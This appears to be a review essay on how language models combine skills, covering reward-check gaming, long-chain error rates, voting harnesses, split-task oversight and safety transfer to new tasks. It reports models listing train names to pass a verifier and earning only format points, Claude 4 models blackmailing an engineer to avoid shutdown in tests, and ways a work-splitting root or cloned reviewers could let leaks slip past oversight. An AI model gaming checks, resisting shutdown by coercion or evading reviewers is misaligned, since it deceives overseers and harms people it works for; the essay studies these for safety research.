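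The difficulty of a problem depends a lot on how its solution is structured. Park and colleagues compared four-number solutions by how many numbers were on each side of the final operation. When the final operation was division, the smallest model answered correctly 88% of the time with two numbers on each side, 77% with three on the left and one on the right, and 61% with one on the left and three on the right.

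An example of the hardest shape is 8/(3 − 8/3) = 24. The model has to write "8/" before the part in brackets that makes the division useful. Park and colleagues call this the lookahead bottleneck. A similar problem arises in ordinary addition, where a model has to write the leftmost digit before it has added the columns to its right.

To test this explanation, they had a model write each operation before its numbers, as in div(8, sub(3, div(8, 3))). The model then has to plan ahead whichever side is longer, and the difference between the two lopsided shapes mostly disappeared. The bottleneck also seems to be smaller in larger models. At its best point in training, the 7-billion-parameter model got 83% and 80% on the two lopsided kinds of division.

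Park and colleagues' study of a theorem-proving model provides weak evidence of the same effect in mathematical proofs. Of the two-part proofs the model learned from before reinforcement learning, 35% had the longer part second. Of the finished model's own two-part proofs on a sample of the same problems, 29% did. The researchers had no copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, so they can't be sure that this training caused the change.

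### What explains the different results

All three studies found that a model can learn to combine skills by practicing on combined tasks, and that this also helps with somewhat longer tasks. The benefit shrinks quickly as tasks get longer. The findings on the limits of transfer are also consistent. Training on combined tasks with ordinary search trees helped only modestly with two-dimensional ones, which need an extra operation, and practice with strings did not help at all with Countdown when the model lacked Countdown's basics.

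The evidence is less consistent on whether the training has to be reinforcement learning. In the experiment with strings, reinforcement learning did far better than rejection fine-tuning. He, Li and colleagues also compared it with supervised training on step-by-step solutions written by a program. The supervised model did well on problems of the sizes it had trained on, but much worse on larger ones. Park and colleagues got 33% on five-number puzzles after supervised training and 68% after reinforcement learning, but their supervised examples contained solutions without any reasoning.

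Ma and Anand found almost the opposite. Supervised examples taught their models to write two-step programs, but models trained on one-step programs and then with reinforcement learning scored 0% on this task. Reinforcement learning on a model that had already seen two-step programs brought only small gains and did not enable it to write longer ones.

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from. The string model could already solve some pairs if it got enough attempts, so there were correct answers to reward. A model that never produces a correct two-step program gets no reward for one, so it can't improve.

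The quality of the supervised examples also matters. Rejection fine-tuning trained the string model only on its own correct answers, and the model rarely combined functions correctly before this training. Better examples can work, as they did when Zhao, Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned small models on Skill-Mix texts written by GPT-4.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They taught versions of a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or either way. Each method suits one type of puzzle. They then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with more steps. The models that had seen only one method levelled off at 50% to 60% accuracy and never discovered the other. The model that had seen both learned which one to use and reached at least 95%. On this account,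 reinforcement learning selects among methods the model already has and extends them to harder problems, but the model has to learn those methods in earlier training.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, are more optimistic. Their transformer learned to simplify strings of symbols one step at a time, and was then rewarded only for correct final answers. It began merging several steps into one and reused the merged steps on new problems. Rejection fine-tuning with the same kind of feedback produced many merged steps that broke the rules. The two groups disagree partly about wording, since a merged step could be called either a new strategy or an improvement of an old one.

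### What a reward for the final answer leaves open

The model in Abdulsalam and colleagues' study learned to merge steps without being told to. This differed from the procedure in its earlier training, but the merged steps were valid, so they should also work on new problems. Rewarding the final answer doesn't guarantee valid steps, because an invalid procedure gets the same reward whenever its answer passes the check.

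*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from puzzles about trains. The model is given descriptions of several trains and the direction each one is going, and has to find a rule such as "trains with a red car go east". A program checks whether the rule gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle. Models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family sometimes just listed the eastbound trains by name. Such a list passes the check but can't be used to predict the direction of any other train.

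Helff and colleagues caught these answers by renaming the trains and checking each answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. GPT-5 mini gave no such lists at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and 84 at the highest. The researchers also trained two copies of a model, changing only the checking program. The copy trained with the original check increasingly learned to exploit it, while the copy trained with renamed trains did not. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) likewise found that training against a flawed check can raise a language model's reward while its answers become less correct.

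Park and colleagues ran into a simpler version of this problem. They gave 0.1 points for writing the answer in the right format and 0.9 for getting it right. The smaller models often learned to earn only the format points and stopped reasoning about the puzzle. The 1.5-billion-parameter model kept doing this in all three runs when it was trained only on three-number puzzles, but moved past it in all three runs when it was trained only on four-number puzzles.

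A stricter check of the answer removes some of these shortcuts, but it doesn't specify how the model should combine its skills. Suppose an office agent should check that a supplier is authorised before sending it the order book. The reward program checks only that the order book arrived and that the log contains the authorisation check. If every supplier in training is authorised, an agent that sends the order book first and checks afterwards gets full marks. The first time it deals with an unauthorised supplier, it will send the customers' data before finding out that the supplier is unauthorised.

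Developers could avoid this by including unauthorised suppliers in training, or by scoring the order of the steps. He, Li and colleagues considered scoring intermediate steps for their trees and arrays, but requiring the model to write each intermediate state in a form that a program could read made its final answers worse. Scoring steps should be easier with an agent's actions, because the software it uses can record when it checked the supplier and when it sent the file. If the agent combines its skills inside its reasoning, there may be no such record to score.

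## Long chains of steps and splitting the work

The models that practised pairs of string functions could sometimes manage chains of three or four, but useful work often takes hundreds of steps. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied why GPT-4 and its predecessors failed at long chains. They described each task as a computation graph, with a point for every value that a procedure works out and arrows from the values it depends on. For 7 × 49, the school method goes through these values:

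1. 7 × 9 = 63, so the last digit is 3 and the carry is 6.
2. 7 × 4 = 28, and adding the carry gives 34.
3. Writing 34 in front of the 3 gives 343.

Longer numbers make the graph deeper, with longer chains of dependent steps, and wider, with more values to track at once. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers got longer.

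Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every intermediate step. The researchers spent another $90,000 on much longer training to see whether a general method would emerge late, but none did.

They concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations seen in training. When a model got a product right, the partial calculations it needed had appeared in the training data more often than when it got one wrong. This is only a correlation, and common fragments may also be easier. But the written steps were another sign that the models weren't following the procedure. When the models correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, their steps contained at least one mistake 82.3% of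 the time.

Dziri and colleagues also argued mathematically that long chains must fail. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step, and let c be the most that chance can do to turn a wrong value back into the right one. If s_n is the probability of being right after n steps, then

s_n ≤ (1 − ε − c) s_{n−1} + c,

and in the long run the probability can't exceed c/(c + ε). With ε at 1% and c at 0.1%, the limit is 9%. The argument is sound, but it assumes that a model recovers from mistakes only by luck. A model that checks its work can have a much higher c, and a program that compares several answers can make ε much smaller.

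### Multiplication since then

Models can now multiply larger numbers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models got more than half of products right with eight-digit numbers. Smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four digits, and all the models failed at 15. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models exceed 90% on three-digit numbers without writing any steps, but frontier models still could not handle five digits this way. These tests date from April and July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra. A model can also write a line of code to get the product.

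The errors still follow patterns. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that accuracy depends strongly on the total number of digits times the number of nonzero digits. By this measure, 4321 × 3987 is four times as much work as 4000 × 3000. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) found that when small Qwen models get one of the lower digits wrong, the wrong digit usually still matches the correct one in being odd or even.

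Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, dispute that such failures show an inability to compose. They propose that attention picks up a little noise from irrelevant tokens, and that the noise builds up until it tips the output to a wrong token. In the simplest version of their formula, the accuracy on a task of length c is

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where r is a noise rate. If r is 0.001, accuracy is above 99.9% at length 10, 92% at length 20, 67% at length 30 and only 10% at length 100. So accuracy can stay near 100% and then drop steeply although the model does the same thing throughout.

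The full formula, which has one more adjustable number, fitted the results of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on nearly all of the eight tasks, including multiplication. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because it used different methods for different lengths. When the prompt prescribed a method, the formula fitted again. A constant error rate per token did not fit well.

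A good fit doesn't prove that noisy attention is the cause, since the researchers did not look inside the models. But they also tried a prompt that labels every digit with its place, which should help the model attend to the right digit. With this prompt, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied better than Pro did with the ordinary prompt.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A similar disagreement arose over the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

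*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models that reason in writing, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on this and three other puzzles. The models solved small Hanoi puzzles, began to fail at seven or eight disks, and solved none that were slightly larger. As they approached total failure, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help. The paper suggested that current methods may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

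*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) blamed the design of the tests. In one of the other puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat. No solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but the researchers had counted the models' answers to these cases as failures. Lawsen also argued that long lists of Hanoi moves exceed the models' output limits, and that some models stop on purpose and write that the pattern continues. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, the models nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were only a few trials.

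The objection about the river puzzle was right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases from a revised version. The objection about length explains much less. An eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, and the models had 64,000. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop early. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40, and stopping early would not explain a wrong move.

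The programs show that the models could produce the correct method, so they probably failed at carrying it out. Even a very low error rate can cause such failures. If errors are independent, a model that gets 0.27% of its moves wrong will fail half of all eight-disk puzzles. Raju and Netrapalli gave models an explicit rule for ten disks with shuffled labels, and accuracy still declined with the number of moves much as their formula predicts. This makes a lack of understanding a less likely cause, but the models are still unreliable at following long procedures.

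### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, chose a puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For an even chance of making no error, the error rate ε has to satisfy

(1 − ε)^1,048,575 = 0.5,

which gives about 0.66 errors per million moves. The model they used, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 mini, makes about one error per thousand moves even when it sees one move at a time. At that rate, its chance of finishing would be about 1 in 10^456.

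Their harness works as follows:

1. It gives the model the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. The harness makes the same call again until one reply has three more votes than any other.
4. It gives the winning move and position to a new call, which sees nothing else of what happened before.

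To see why voting helps so much, let p be the probability that a single reply is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong replies agree with each other. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right reply wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Every sequence of votes that the right reply wins has a mirror image, with right and wrong votes swapped, that the wrong reply wins. The winning sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. With p = 0.999, this gives:

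| Lead needed | Errors per million moves | Chance of no error with 20 disks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1.0 | 35% |
| 3 votes | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors about a thousand times rarer. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer jobs need slightly more votes per step. Even a model that is right 90% of the time on each step would have better than even odds of finishing the job if the required lead were seven votes.

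The harness completed the puzzle without error. The calculation assumes that votes are independent, which was only nearly true here. More steps than expected had two wrong votes at the start, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. The harness therefore discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since rambling often indicates that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Replies over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time.

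So a model that can't reliably write out a thousand moves can make a million correct ones if a program keeps track of the position. The soft-prompt skills that failed in a single call also worked when split across separate calls. But the researchers supplied the strategy and decided how to divide the work, so the result shows that the model can follow a plan but gives little evidence about whether it can make one.

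### When most of the votes are wrong

Voting works only if the right reply is more likely than any wrong one at every step. If a model gives the right reply 40% of the time and the same wrong reply otherwise, more voting makes the result worse. The right reply wins 23% of the time when a reply needs a lead of three votes to win, and less than 2% of the time when it needs a lead of ten.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such steps in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. A row of red checkers and a row of blue ones must swap places by sliding into a single gap or jumping over one checker of the other colour. With 12 checkers of each colour, this takes only 168 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini got most of these moves right almost every time, but got a few wrong more than half the time. When it made a mistake, it had usually chosen the right move but copied the new position incorrectly, leaving out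 one checker from a long run of the same colour. With one call per move and voting, it solved 16% of these puzzles.

Larger pieces worked better. At the hardest step of a puzzle with 15 checkers per colour, GPT-5.2 was correct half of the time when its call began with that step. When the call began two moves earlier, the model was correct every time. Pushkin and Abbé therefore have the model write eight moves ahead whenever the first votes disagree, and they collect votes on each move from calls with different starting points. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 12 checkers per colour from 16% to 56%, but used more than four times as many tokens. The method still misses a hard step if the first votes all agree on the same wrong move.

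They also found that different models have trouble with different steps, so using a mixture of models might help. But getting a million moves right in the Tower of Hanoi evidently doesn't guarantee getting 168 moves right in another puzzle.

### Keeping each call on familiar ground

In both puzzles, researchers decided how to split the work. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained models to split it themselves. They argue that a good harness keeps every call "locally in-distribution", meaning that each prompt is of a kind the model can handle, even if the whole task is new to it.

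They mainly study the Recursive Language Model, a harness that keeps a long input in a file outside the model's prompt. Suppose the task is to count the complaints among 10,000 customer messages. The main model call, or root, writes a short program that cuts the file into batches, sends each batch to a separate call and adds up the counts. With 80,000 messages, the same program makes more calls. The root has written such a program before, and the other calls still receive batches of the usual size. An ordinary agent would instead collect everything it reads in one growing prompt, which might become longer than any it was trained on.

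To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-30B with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the longest case, inputs grew from at most 64,000 tokens to as many as 4 million. With the recursive harness, the model improved on the long versions as it improved on the short ones. Without a harness, it often improved on the short versions but less on the long ones. When a task needed only code, such as following links in a graph, a harness without separate calls also did well. The separate calls mattered most when the model had to read and judge every item.

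In a different experiment, researchers produced RLM-27B by fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B on about 9,500 successful runs of invented tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 looked at non-test examples for each of eight difficult benchmarks and designed tasks with the same kind of solution. In the same harness, the model's average score on the benchmarks rose from 46.1 to 58.5, a relative gain of 26.9%, which is the figure in the paper's summary. On one benchmark the score rose from 51 to 82, and on another by only 0.1 points.

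The invented tasks imitate the benchmarks, so the gain shows that a model can learn a way of splitting tasks that someone has already worked out. It is weaker evidence that the model can find a good way to split an unfamiliar task.

### Splits that don't fit the task

The same paper contains evidence that finding the right split is hard. When the researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B only on the short tasks from the first experiment, its average on the eight benchmarks rose by just 2.4 points, because most of them need a different kind of split. A harness can even lower scores. Before any training, Qwen3-30B averaged 22.6 on these benchmarks without a harness and 15.3 with the recursive one.

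Zhang and colleagues also joined benchmark tasks into chains of four, where solving one task unlocks the next. They used only tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time when given them separately. If its errors were independent, it should have completed at least 90% of the chains, but it completed 55% because it tried to do all four tasks in one growing prompt. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness lowered the completion rate to 47%, while training on examples of such handovers raised it to 78%. The model therefore had to learn to split up the work as a skill separate from solving the tasks.

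Even a model that splits tasks well needs tasks whose parts can each be done using only the information it receives about the others. In the earlier task of finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers, giving each half of the list to a separate call works only if each call also reports the largest sum of a run that touches the dividing line, and someone has to realise this before splitting the list.

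Planning is often hard to separate in this way. Suppose an agent is choosing between two roads, each with two stages. The first road takes 1 minute and then 100, and the second takes 5 minutes and then 5 more. A model call that compares only the first stage will choose the road that takes 101 minutes in total, and voting won't help because every copy of the model will correctly answer that 1 is less than 5. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) shows that choosing whichever step looks best at the moment can lead to arbitrarily bad plans, and that keeping several candidate plans doesn't remove the problem if the agent scores them the same way. Looking even one step ahead avoids some of these mistakes.

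Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important problems can be split into steps that are each easy enough. They tried having models split up the multiplication of large numbers, and they describe the first results as promising.

### Checking work in pieces

Splitting is also a proposal for overseeing AI systems whose work is too complicated for a person to judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call their version iterated amplification. It builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a simple form:

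1. A person answers a hard question with the help of a model, for example by giving it easier sub-questions.
2. Training makes the model imitate the answers that the person and the model gave together.
3. The person uses the improved model to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

The person and the model together can also inspect each new version of the model. Suppose a programming agent rewrites 200 files and nobody has time to read them all. The person could ask a model what each file does with customers' data, then use the 200 answers to judge the whole change. This is safe only if sound answers about each file add up to a sound judgement of the whole change.

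The million-move result supports this idea by showing that a program can build an almost perfectly reliable process out of unreliable calls, as long as each piece is easy and errors are mostly independent. Meyerson and colleagues see several advantages for safety. A call that is given only one small step can do little harm, and a developer can restrict and audit it. Separate calls also have less opportunity to collude, and small models, which the researchers consider less risky, can do most of the work. Each call also has to pass on its result as text, which leaves a record of every step, although a model's reasoning within a step may remain hidden.

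However, the puzzle had properties that oversight usually lacks. Everyone agreed on the rules, the position contained all the information needed for the next call, and a sequence of correct moves was certain to solve it. Christiano and colleagues also tested their method on algorithmic tasks, where it learned complex behaviour efficiently. Such tasks have definite answers, so success on them is little evidence of how the method would handle questions where people disagree on what counts as safe.

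A more serious problem is that harm may not be visible in any single piece. Suppose an office agent must not share customers' names together with their home addresses, and it sends a supplier two files. One lists names and customer numbers, and the other lists customer numbers and home addresses. A different reviewer checks each file, finds no name next to an address, and approves it. The supplier can then use the customer numbers to match names to addresses. More reviewers for each file would not help, because both reviewers applied the rule correctly to what they saw.

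Reviewers that are copies of one model can also all make the same mistake without colluding, as o4-mini did with the checkers. A model that deliberately overlooks something would likewise do so in every copy, and a vote would then make its answer look more trustworthy. Using different models should help with unintentional mistakes, unless they all find the same cases hard.

The split itself needs checking too. In the recursive harness, the root determines what every other call sees. If such a root divided the agent's files for review, it could separate names from addresses by accident, or on purpose if it had learned to avoid objections. Reviewing only the answers to the root's questions would miss this, so someone also has to review the questions.

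Developers can test an oversight scheme by planting leaks spread over several pieces and counting how many the reviewers catch. Reviewers will probably catch more if their pieces overlap, like the sequences of moves that Pushkin and Abbé use, or if someone looks at everything the supplier will receive. Looking at everything is easy with two files, but nobody can do it with a million steps, which is why the work was split.

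## Safe behaviour on tasks not seen in training

An office agent that must keep customers' home addresses private has to combine this rule with every job it does, including kinds it never practised in training.

In earlier research, agents could often carry out tasks they had never practised, but were less likely to do so safely. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this gap is not only a fault of current training methods that better training would fix. It is at least partly inherent in safety, the paper argues, because the safe way to do a task depends on the task in a more complicated way than the simplest way does. UK AISI's open research questions include the broader problem of models that seem aligned in training but stop being so in new situations.

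### Copying a safe teacher and a careless one

Slutzky and colleagues distinguish two kinds of safety. Risk avoidance means staying out of situations the designers have banned, such as when a drone keeps away from a restricted area. Risk handling means coping with trouble the agent can't avoid, such as a gust of wind or a phishing message.

The researchers train two agents, each to imitate a different teacher on the same set of tasks. One teacher acts safely, and the other ignores safety. The researchers then give both agents new tasks and measure the imitation error, which is how far each agent's actions differ from those of its own teacher.

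The agents are not compared on how well they complete the tasks, because acting safely can make them do worse. A drone that copied its teacher perfectly and flew around a restricted area would take longer to arrive than one that flew through it, and so would score worse.

### How sharply the right behaviour changes

The theory uses the Lipschitz constant, which measures how sharply the right behaviour changes as the task changes. If f(θ) is the right behaviour for task θ, the Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which

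|f(θ₁) − f(θ₂)| ≤ L × |θ₁ − θ₂|

holds for every pair of tasks. When θ is a single number, L is the steepest slope of f. Suppose the nearest task an agent has practised is 0.1 away from the new one, and the agent simply does what was right there. If L is 2, its behaviour is off by at most 0.2. If L is 10, it could be off by 1.

Slutzky and colleagues calculate this for linear-quadratic control, a standard problem in engineering. A one-dimensional example is a controller that has to keep a trolley at a mark while bumps push it away. Let x be the trolley's distance from the mark, u the controller's push and w the bump. Left alone, the trolley rolls three quarters of the way back in each step, so its next distance is

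x/4 + u + w.

The penalty at each step is qx² + u², where x is the distance from the mark and u is the controller's push. The number q defines the task, and a higher q calls for more precision. The best controller for each task pushes back in proportion to the distance, with u = −kx, so learning every task means learning the right k for every q.

A controller that ignores safety treats the bumps as random and expects them to average out. For small q, its best k is about 4q/15. A safe controller prepares for the worst possible bumps of a given total strength, a requirement that engineers call H∞-robustness. For small q, the worst case is a long, steady push in one direction. The trolley then settles at a distance of w/(3/4 + k), and each step costs

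(q + k²) w² / (3/4 + k)².

This is lowest when k = 4q/3, so the safe k rises five times as steeply with q as the ordinary one. After a random bump, the trolley mostly returns by itself, so correcting it is hardly worth the effort. A steady push keeps it away from the mark, so correction is worth more. If q goes from 0.075 to 0.15, the ordinary k rises from 0.018 to 0.034 and the safe k from 0.1 to 0.2.

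In the general problem, x and u are lists of numbers. A matrix A takes the place of 1/4 and determines how long deviations last. B determines how strongly actions affect the system, R sets the price of effort, and Q replaces q as the task. Let K_safe and K_unsafe be the functions that give the best controller for each Q with and without the safety requirement, and let Lip stand for the Lipschitz constant. Slutzky and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,

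Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖² ‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(K_unsafe).

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a list of numbers, and likewise for the other matrices. The number α lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 if deviations last longest in the direction in which actions are most effective and least penalized.

The theorem has three conditions. First, deviations must die out quickly by themselves, with ‖A‖ below 0.41 at most, so the system must lose more than half of any deviation in each step. Second, A, B and the matrix that describes the bumps must be symmetric, and the order in which these three and R are multiplied must not affect the result. This lets the proof split the problem into one-dimensional problems like the trolley's. The third condition is milder and concerns the direction that determines α.

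The factor in front of Lip(K_unsafe) can be arbitrarily large, but when it is less than one, the theorem doesn't show that safe control is steeper. For the trolley, the factor is only 2/3, although the true ratio is at least 5. In randomly generated four-dimensional systems, the estimated ratio was always above one, even when the conditions did not hold.

The factor becomes arbitrarily large as ‖A‖ approaches zero, when the system settles almost immediately by itself. An ordinary controller then has almost nothing to do in any task, so its behaviour barely changes between tasks. The ratio becomes huge because Lip(K_unsafe) is tiny, and safe control need not be especially sensitive.

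A steep function can also be easy to learn. The safe k for the trolley rises in a straight line until q reaches 3/16 and then stays at 1/4, so a learner biased towards this shape could learn the function from a few practised tasks. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they use the Lipschitz constant as a stand-in for difficulty and rely on earlier research to link the two. Their experiments are therefore needed to show that agents have more trouble with new tasks when they copy a safe teacher.

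### From linear control to customer records

The first experiment uses linear-quadratic control with ten-dimensional systems. In one version, the agent matches its teacher exactly on every training task, as it would with unlimited data. In the other, it learns from a limited number of examples.

In the second experiment, a small neural network controls the four rotors of a simulated quadcopter, and each task is a position to fly to. One of the two safe teachers avoids a fixed set of randomly placed cubes, which tests risk avoidance. The other has learned to cope with the worst possible push within a strength limit, which tests risk handling. The careless teacher flies towards the target without accounting for cubes or pushes.

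In the third experiment, the language model Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, works with customer records in a simulated web browser. A typical task is to create an account with a given name and email address. The teacher is OpenAI's GPT-5.2, prompted with or without safety requirements. These requirements include telling the user before saving personal information (risk avoidance) and warning the user about an invalid email address (risk handling).

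The average imitation errors were:

| Experiment | Teacher | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control, unlimited data | Safe | 0 | 1,266 |
| | Careless | 0 | 14 |
| Linear control, limited data | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| | Careless | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids cubes | 0.61 | 145 |
| | Safe, withstands pushes | 0.71 | 194 |
| | Careless | 0.33 | 25 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
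| | Careless | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The errors are comparable only within an experiment. In every experiment, the agents copied both kinds of teacher about equally well on the training tasks, given the variation between runs, but on new tasks they copied the safe teacher clearly less well than the other kind.

With limited data, the error on new tasks was larger with the safe teacher than with the careless one, by a factor of about 120 in linear control, six to eight for the quadcopter, and only 1.5 for customer records. The quadcopter results fit poorly with the claim that ability transfers while safety does not, because neither transferred well. Even with the careless teacher, the agent's error was 75 times as large on new targets as on familiar ones. The customer records fit the claim best, since the error rose from familiar to new tasks by only 7% with the careless teacher but by 57% with the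 safe one.

### What carries over to larger agents

The language model in this experiment is tiny by current standards. A frontier model is trained on a great deal of text about privacy and fraud, so it has a better chance of inferring why a teacher warns a user about an email address. The small model also wasn't shown the safety requirements, which were in the prompt of its teacher, GPT-5.2. It was given only the task, the web pages and its own earlier commands, and had to infer the requirements from the teacher's actions, whereas many real agents are given the rules directly.

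Imitation error also counts every departure from the teacher, including harmless ones, so it doesn't tell us how often the agent broke a rule.

The results may not be specific to safety. The safe teacher has more to do than the careless one, and any extra requirement might transfer badly. Slutzky and colleagues could test this with a third teacher that follows a requirement of similar complexity but unrelated to safety, such as filing a copy of each new record in a folder that depends on the customer's industry. If the filing transferred just as badly, the difficulty would come from combining requirements with tasks. This is plausible because, in the experiments with up to 12 constraints on one answer, models met all the constraints less often as the number grew, even though most of them had nothing to do with safety.

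Constraints also differ in how much they depend on the task. "Never delete a file" requires the same thing in every job, and a program outside the model can enforce it. The rule about home addresses is harder to enforce, because a courier needs a customer's address and a supplier of printer paper doesn't. A filter that removed every address would stop deliveries. Slutzky and colleagues' argument applies mainly to rules of this second kind. They suggest looking for representations of tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relation between them. For example, the office agent might first determine who will receive a file and what that person needs, then apply the same rule to that information in every job.

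Finally, all three experiments use imitation. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, reports a more encouraging result with reinforcement learning. After training on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial traits, the model improved on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including tests outside the domains it had trained on. The gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This is consistent with the theory, under which safety can transfer, but less easily than ability. Still, it is a reason not to treat the customer-records result as a forecast for frontier models. Refusal training has also covered fewer combinations of tasks and situations than capability training, so some of the difference in how well safety and ability transfer may come from that narrower coverage.

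### Teaching the reasons for a rule

In Anthropic's tests with fictional companies, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to gaps in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. This was enough for chatbots, but it did not prepare the model to act by itself inside a company's email system. The researchers think that in such unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Claude behaved worse in a test when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

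To train the model on the missing combination, the researchers generated scenarios much like the tests, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option. Across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

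The researchers next generated new answers to the same kind of scenario, using prompts that encouraged the model to think about its values and obligations, and removed those prompts before training. The model again did the right thing in every transcript, but this time it usually explained why. Training on these answers lowered the rate to about 3%.

One training set consisted of conversations in which a person facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and Claude gives a thoughtful answer that accords with its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Although this set contained no scenarios like those in the tests, a model trained on only 3 million tokens of it did about as well on the tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled them, and better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. A model that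 has learned to advise someone else against blackmail can evidently apply what it learned to its own actions, when it is using tools and nobody has asked for advice.

But the comparison between 15% and 3% doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. The prompts used to produce the better answers also encouraged honesty, openness and respect for human decisions, so those answers may have shown better conduct in other ways. The quality of the advice also mattered a great deal. In the last step of producing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

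Two other methods also helped. In a separate experiment, training on both documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and such gains lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers also added descriptions of tools to existing chat exercises. The requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use for them, yet the model improved somewhat faster on the tests. This method covers more combinations with little extra work, since it at least trains the model to refuse harmful requests while tools are available.

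Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios that resemble the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. Kutasov and colleagues also caution that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios and that they ran most experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

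### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

OpenAI has moved in a similar direction with its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explains that OpenAI made the change because models, as they take more consequential actions, need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

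According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec explains existing principles more clearly, and the company is exploring new training methods to help models learn the five values. OpenAI has not yet published results from these methods, and it says its models do not fully reflect the Model Spec. The revision is therefore evidence of what OpenAI thinks safe behaviour on new tasks requires, but not evidence that its approach works.

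Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the new Model Spec is much like the old one. In his reading, it still consists of principles and rules for action, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasises character. He also objects that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations support the same response. Such examples don't show a model what to do when considerations conflict.

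If an example of good behaviour satisfies both the privacy rule and the manager's wishes, a model can learn from it to follow either one. The addition data without carries had the same weakness, since two different procedures gave the same answers.

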